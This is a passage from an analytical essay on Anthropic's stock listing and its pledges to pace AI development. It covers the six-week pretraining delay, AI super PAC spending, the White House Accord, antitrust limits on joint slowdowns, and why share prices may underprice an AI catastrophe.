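Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, doubts that the trust would use this power against the founders. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That description fits its early choices of director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. He also concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, Anthropic's staff would have a formal say in a dispute between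 the founders and the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave.

Suppliers have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on them in several ways. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the further financing Anthropic could request from it, to $10 billion. That financing comes with conditions. Some suppliers also compete with Anthropic, as *The Register* notes in a passage quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). A supplier that competes with Anthropic might not mind if it slowed down, particularly if it kept paying its bills.

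Anthropic doesn't need to raise money soon. In the first half of the year, it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash, more than its operating loss of about $700 million, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). The interest will shrink as the company spends the cash on computing, but for now shareholders and lenders couldn't stop it from slowing down by withholding new money.

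### What Anthropic told investors about pacing

Anthropic's leaders can slow down, but the prospectus gave investors reason to think they wouldn't do so alone. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would accept the other parts of "pacing the frontier" only if they applied to the whole industry. He also thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company.

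Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It also suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down.

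Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement is harder to reconcile with pacing. Mowshowitz identifies it as the core of the business plan the company described to investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors in the same document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so those who bought the shares had seen both the plan and the warning.

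A prospectus is an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Investors can sue if it misleads them, so companies describe everything that might go wrong and avoid promises they may not keep. Anthropic's legal duties and voting structure, as it describes them on the first page, would not stop its directors from slowing down alone.

Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced two steps that no rival had agreed to match. Anthropic would delay training its next model, and after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. So Mowshowitz's conclusion was wrong if it meant that Anthropic would do nothing alone. But Amodei also wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has so far committed alone to less than a quarter of that wait. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that Anthropic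 will slow down alone if it gives up little by doing so, but wants a common rule for anything more.

### The six-week delay

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that business and political pressure would not set the pace of the company's work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Eleven days later he announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

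Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they follow people's intentions and values. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from teams including reinforcement learning and pretraining. Dozens had already moved in earlier months. According to Nolan, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

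The cost of a six-week pause is hard to work out from outside the company. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, six weeks of that spending comes to about $2.2 billion. The true cost could be much lower, because the company can use the chips for customers or smaller experiments in the meantime. It could be higher if the next product is late and customers leave for a better one.

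Shareholders didn't seem worried. The shares had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Even if other news caused the rise, the developer announced a short delay days after listing without an immediate fall in its share price.

Anthropic's 42-day postponement of pretraining may have had little effect on the race. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that it delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Even three days is only about 7% of the postponement. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue in the meantime, so much of the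 progress that would have gone into a model in November can go into the January one instead.

If one of the three developers in Gan's baseline finished two and a half days later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74.9%. This estimate combines two models with different assumptions, and it leaves out the work of the people Anthropic moved to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

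The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff period, because the delay would recur with every new model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

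Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that developers would lose little by waiting because they could continue research with their best existing model, which would be only slightly behind. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". On these estimates, neither Anthropic's own steps nor the 60-day wait would provide nearly that much time.

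Amodei compares Anthropic's speed with how fast it could go, while Häggström, one of his critics, compares it with how fast would be safe. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC AI could let a company that had been driving at 60 miles an hour go at 200, and that Anthropic was choosing 90. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens his offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. By Häggström's measure, a company could give up most of its possible speed and still be going too fast.

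### Does Anthropic need to stay in front?

On 18 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). Some of the others wanted AI to develop faster, so signing did not necessarily mean supporting a slowdown.

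On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them. According to Huamani, Coxon had written that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by being part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect. He argues that this "race to the top" works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others.

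Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be more careful. He considers Anthropic's own precautions inadequate, so he doesn't think persuading rivals to copy them is worth the extra speed. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

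There is some evidence that Anthropic's choices influence other developers. Anthropic committed on its own to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and the White House Accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But Altman had already said in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, that developers might have to pace themselves, so Anthropic's example may not have been what persuaded him. Evaluators also cost a developer much less than a long delay would, so a rival that copies Anthropic's evaluators might not copy its delays.

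Karpf doesn't think the company winning the race should decide how fast everyone goes, even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic profits from the lead it says it needs for safety, and it could use the same argument to justify almost any speed. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so but says that at other times it hasn't.

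Anthropic could test part of this disagreement by slowing down enough to fall to second place. If other companies kept copying its precautions, then it never needed the lead. The test would be a large risk, because Anthropic might not be able to catch up again. Meanwhile, a rival it trusts less might sell customers models similar to the ones it held back.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer that AI research pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so one company couldn't provide enough time by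 stopping alone, even if it were free to do so.

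## Does the investment boom make the race harder for governments to restrain?

A developer that won't slow down much on its own might still accept a rule that applied to all developers, but politicians would probably have to make that rule. Investors can put pressure on politicians by funding election campaigns and by arguing that any limit would let China win. The boom also supports economic growth and people's pensions, which gives politicians their own reasons to leave AI companies alone.

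### Money in elections

Two networks of super PACs led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigning as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

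*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. At this year's pace, the four largest cloud companies spend about that much on data centres and equipment every hour. The $79 million excludes lobbying and state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all issues, including AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

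The two networks spent much of their money fighting each other. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million of spending in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic contest in New York. Alex Bores, a candidate there, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Stan, whose figures are slightly higher, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

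Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

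Election results may understate the effect of the AI super PACs' spending, because a politician might drop a bill to avoid facing a $10 million campaign. The AI super PACs copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* that the crypto super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses in November have weakened that influence. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors could easily give more.

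Money from the boom also funds campaigns for regulation. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes towards elections. In the New York race, the side that wanted stronger rules lost despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponents.

### Growth and pensions

Economic dependence on the investment boom could influence even politicians who never meet a donor. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, so the economy depends on AI less than this figure suggests. But in November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advises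 President Trump on AI, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession.

Savers depend on these companies too. Most index funds hold shares in proportion to companies' market value, so a pension fund that tracks the market has more of its money in AI as AI shares rise. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If a limit on AI development cut their value by 30%, the index would fall by about 10% even if no other share price changed.

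Senator Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned of the danger to savers before Anthropic's listing. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that she wrote to Amodei in October 2026, saying regulators should look harder at the dangers before ordinary investors' money was exposed to them. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, she complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to Americans' retirements and the financial system if the listing went wrong. She called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to protect investors, and on Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI.

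Warren worried about savers if the listing went badly. Their holdings would also make ordering a deliberate slowdown more politically damaging, because voters would notice the loss in their pensions straight away but never see the catastrophe that the slowdown had prevented.

A limit on capability research might still do less damage to the economy than to share prices. Data centres would keep serving customers, while share prices depend heavily on what investors expect from future models. The government also has less reason to protect any one AI company when that company has several rivals. Sacks made this point in November 2025, when he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies.

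Dependence can also lead to stricter rules. Governments supervise banks closely because bank failures would hurt so many people. Amodei cites this supervision as a precedent for his proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

### Fear of losing to China

In his statement opening the White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump calls American technological dominance "a national security imperative" because other countries are racing for it too. Some investors had argued this earlier. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk was that China would win, and that American companies should therefore build AI as fast as they could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also warned of a Chinese victory in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and then started an investment fund of the same name. Both men may be right, but they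 stand to profit if politicians believe them.

The argument about Chinese competition is strongest against long delays that apply only to American companies. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If Chinese developers were less than four months behind and kept up their pace, they could reach it first. But slower American progress might slow them too, if they rely on copying American models, as Anthropic alleges.

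The argument doesn't apply to a rule that China also follows. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. If so, each country might pace itself out of self-interest, provided the danger was high enough and each could quickly see what the other was doing. Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments, though he says these steps could overlap. The last step depends on checking whether a rival state is complying, which would be much harder than checking a company in California.

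### Voters push back

The boom has also made AI companies unpopular. On 3 November 2026 the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Stan. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

These voters were restricting buildings, and a company that can't build in one town can try another. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and research would slow. The effect might be modest. In Gan's model, halving a developer's research computing power adds only about four months to the takeoff period. Scarcity would also help the companies that already have data centres.

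In polls, people express broader concerns. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). We can't tell from a poll how many of these people would change their vote over these concerns.

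The midterm results are harder to interpret. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign spending, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may explain why the super PACs avoided close races. But most Republicans in the closest races lost whether their AI money came from opponents or supporters of regulation, so the results may reflect a poor election for Republicans more than voters' views on AI.

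The industry's wealth has also drawn political attacks. Senator Bernie Sanders says a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" are endangering humanity, and promised in September to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) also urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

### The White House Accord

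Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Developers that follow the accord set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

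- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves room to turn these steps into law later, but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies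 can still decide how much oversight they get.

Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this.

The audits could still make AI safer. If they made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept to the same pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers in the model respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

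Auditors could also help enforce a speed limit if governments or companies agreed on one later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if each company can find out soon enough when a rival speeds up. The accord's auditors check only whether safety controls work, and nobody has to publish their findings, so a rival would learn little about how fast a company was moving. Amodei's embedded evaluators would come closer to meeting the model's condition, since they would see training as it happened and could check whether the company was keeping its promises.

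### Bills, a letter and agreed limits

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would achieve Leading the Future's main aim of overriding stronger state laws.

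Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

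Outside Congress, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to support work with other countries on the tools that pacing would require. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

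| Proposal | Is it binding? | Would it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly | Only by blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | It could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the government used the power |
| Open letter | No | No, but it asks for tools that a limit would need |
| OpenAI's proposal | Only if developers agree to it | Yes, whenever they reach a limit |

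Requiring approval before a model's release would affect the race less than it might seem, because a developer waiting for approval could still use the new model internally to build the next one. The wait would delay income from customers, though, which might reduce the reward for finishing first.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's baseline, three racing developers complete the whole takeoff period in that time. The limits would therefore slow them only if Congress passed the bill well before takeoff began, or if takeoff was slower. Trump has also resisted new AI safety rules, and he could veto any of these bills.

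OpenAI's proposal depends on measuring capability, for which the company suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward and can gain abilities without getting better at predicting text.

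Such a limit might change what developers compete for. If a developer could exceed the limit only by proving that its safeguards worked, the leading developer would have a strong commercial reason to do safety research quickly. It would also have a reason to exaggerate how good its safeguards were, so the result would depend on who judged them.

Brockman has given heavily to Leading the Future, signed the accord and helped write this proposal. Someone could, without contradiction, prefer limits that companies set for themselves to government limits. But rivals who set their own limits might be breaking competition law.

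### When may rivals agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so rival AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk violating it. A company can still slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, because the courts protect the right to petition the government.

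Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would probably apply this more lenient rule to companies that jointly test models or write safety standards. A promise to delay new models looks more like an agreement to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies such agreements as one of the main legal risks for developers who cooperate.

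A good motive might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

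Four consumers are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, which they accused on 18 September 2026 of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat this sequence as an offer and an acceptance.

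The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that an agreement between the companies may have harmed paying subscribers. They want three times their losses in damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since public support for pacing doesn't amount to one. Even a weak case could discourage companies from talking to each other about safety.

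AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request with that phrase. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for exemptions at the same time.

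Felstead suggests narrower protection, through either official guidance or a law modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Department of Justice could, for example, issue a "business review letter" stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

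A letter from the department would only partly protect companies, since consumers could still sue. A speed limit set by Congress would protect them better, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics of pacing, including Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Leading companies could keep selling their existing models during a slowdown without worrying that a rival would soon release a better one. Rules that require expensive audits would also burden small companies more than large ones. Horowitz has an interest in the outcome because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

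Officials who want more competition see the race as a success. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that keep overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Competition gives customers better and cheaper products, but in most of the formal models more rivals also mean more danger. A rule that protected a few leaders could therefore make AI both safer and more expensive.

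How much a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on the rule. If every developer had to slow down by the same amount, the leader would stay in front. A ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let others catch up, at least until the leader proved its safeguards and moved on. An exemption could cover only safety standards and the pace of research, leaving agreements on prices illegal. Gan's model supports this distinction, but it doesn't include prices, so it can't show that such an exemption would be harmless to customers.

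## Why might markets underprice a catastrophe caused by AI?

If share prices reflected the full cost of a catastrophe, investors would pay less for a developer that took more risk, and it would have less money to race with. Governments might then have less need to set the pace. Some critics of the AI boom think share prices leave out much of this cost, which would make capital too cheap for developers. They could be making any of three claims, which differ even for something as simple as a fireworks factory:

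- *Overvaluation* means that the shares cost more than they are worth to their owners. For example, people buy shares in the factory without allowing for the chance that an explosion will destroy it.
- *Omitted harm* means that the price is right for the owners but leaves out harm to others. The buyers allow for the loss of the factory, but not for the loss of the houses next door.
- *Misjudged probability* means that investors think a catastrophe is less likely than it really is. They expect an explosion once in 1,000 years, and the true rate is once in 50.

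Investors who underestimate the chance of an explosion at a company will usually pay too much for its shares. But even if they estimate the chance correctly, the share price can leave out the harm to neighbours. And if a catastrophe would kill everyone, misjudging its probability may hardly change the price of shares relative to other investments.

### Harm to people outside the company

The clearest reason to expect share prices to leave out some of the harm is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion a year. Even if the victims took everything the company had, its shareholders would lose only $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion a year. The other $490 billion falls on other people and doesn't affect the share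 price. If the possible harm doubled to $100 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $10 billion a year.

A person or company is "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay all the damages a court might order. As the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 would treat an accident that did $100,000 of damage just like one that did $30,000. Shavell's model implies that a company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant isn't worth the risk, and might then spend too little on making it safe.

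In the $1 trillion example, a safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $250 billion of expected harm a year but save shareholders only $5 billion. If it cost $8 billion, they would be better off without it. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took too little care. If courts counted the $8 billion measure as proper care, a company that adopted it would owe nothing after an accident, so its shareholders would gain by spending $8 billion to avoid the whole $10 billion expected loss. If the measure cost $50 billion, it would still prevent five times its cost in harm, but shareholders would lose money on it under either rule.

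*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect in practice. For a company with large assets, though, the effect matters only in large catastrophes. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for a data breach or a plane crash many times over, so its shareholders already have a reason to prevent those.

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the risks to their investors, which are narrower than the risks to everyone. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or loss of reputation "could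 adversely affect our business". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company for writing little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

The best objection is that many shareholders also own part of the rest of the economy. Consider a pension fund that holds 1% of every listed company, and suppose that $20 trillion of the $50 trillion of harm would fall on other listed companies. The fund would lose $10 billion on the developer and $200 billion on everything else, so it would want the developer to be far more cautious than would be best for the developer's own share price. But selling its AI shares wouldn't protect the fund, because the developer would be just as dangerous under new owners. The fund would have to use its votes, and at Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet the founders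 can outvote outside shareholders. Many of the people at risk also own no shares.

A safer developer may also attract customers and staff, which would give shareholders some of the benefit of its caution. But that benefit would have to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year to close the gap in the example.

### Nobody can collect on a bet on extinction

Suppose a share will pay $200 in ten years and a bond will pay $100 on the same day, provided that humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, if the chance of survival is 99%, the share is worth $198 and the bond $99. If the chance falls to 90%, the share is worth $180 and the bond $90. Both have lost about 9% of their value, so the share still costs twice as much as the bond.

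Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general version. In standard finance theory, an asset that pays Y on some future date has a price today of E[MY], the average of M × Y over all possible futures. M, the "stochastic discount factor", is how much investors today value an extra dollar in each future. After extinction M is zero, because nobody is left to spend the dollar. The price is therefore:

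price = probability of survival × E[MY, given survival]

The probability of survival is the same for two assets that pay on the same date, so it cancels out when we divide one price by the other. The same would happen if AI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was worthless.

The risk of extinction reduces the value of later payments more than earlier ones. If the risk is 1% a year, a payment due next year loses 1% of its value and a payment due in 30 years loses 26%. People who feared extinction would want more interest to lend money for a long time, which is why researchers look for signs of that fear in bond yields.

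A trader who expected extinction would gain little by betting against AI shares and buying bonds, because nobody could collect if it happened and the shares might rise if it didn't. Forecasters who compete for points have the same problem. The forecasting site Metaculus attracts optimistic predictions about human survival partly because "points won't matter if everybody dies", according to a note quoted in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

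This argument doesn't show that AI shares are too expensive for their owners, because after extinction they couldn't spend the money from any other investment either. It supports the claim that investors misjudge the probability of extinction, but only by explaining how the mistake could last, since nobody gets rich by correcting it. It also means that high share prices are poor evidence that extinction is unlikely.

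Investors don't seem to think much about an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that an analyst at the ratings company S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he worried far more about an operational or security failure, such as the flawed software update that lost the security company CrowdStrike a large part of its market value. Malek may think extinction is very unlikely, or he may prefer to think about risks that an investor can do something about.

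The argument is weaker if warnings would come before extinction. A smaller disaster or an alarming test result could frighten other investors while markets were still operating, and a trader who had bet against AI shares could then profit. But the trader would have to pay to keep the bet open until the warning came, which might take years, and a sudden catastrophe might give no warning.

### Disasters that leave survivors

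Most events that researchers call catastrophic would leave survivors. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a million people, the stock market would probably reopen within days, and investors would have to bear their losses.

A different disaster might halve what people can consume, cut the same share's payment from $200 to $50 and leave the bond's payment at $100. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poor. Under a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, it would be worth four times as much to someone whose consumption had halved. The table compares the two kinds of disaster.

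| Disaster | Value of share | Value of bond | Share ÷ bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 1% chance | $198 | $99 | 2.00 |
| Extinction, 10% chance | $180 | $90 | 2.00 |
| Survivable, 1% chance | $200 | $103 | 1.94 |
| Survivable, 10% chance | $200 | $130 | 1.54 |

When a disaster is survivable, bonds become more valuable as insurance, and shares lose value relative to them. Investors who ignore the danger will therefore pay too much for shares, and anyone who sees it before others can profit by buying bonds and selling shares. This makes it easier to argue that shares are overvalued when the risk is a survivable disaster than when it is extinction.

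AI shares might behave differently from the share in this example, because some AI companies could do well while most people suffered. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50%. The owners of private AI companies take most of the gains, and an ordinary household's consumption falls by 25%. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. The household can't buy the private companies, so it buys listed AI shares as partial insurance against its loss. If the chance of such an improvement is 1% each year, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares.

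In Chen's model, investors pay high prices for AI shares partly because they fear AI and want the shares as insurance. Those prices are right for them, which is an objection to the claim that AI shares are overvalued. A higher chance of extinction reduces the extra amount they pay, since the insurance would never pay out. The result depends on numbers chosen for illustration. AI agents wrote most of the paper to specifications from Chen, a Federal Reserve economist. Chen's preface admits several errors in the paper, but none in this result.

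Some investors also think the danger of AI is good for sales. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that warnings about AI were what a company would want before a stock market listing. On this view, if AI is powerful enough to threaten people, governments and businesses will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Other investors feared that the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their holdings.

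### Safety benefits people who don't pay for it

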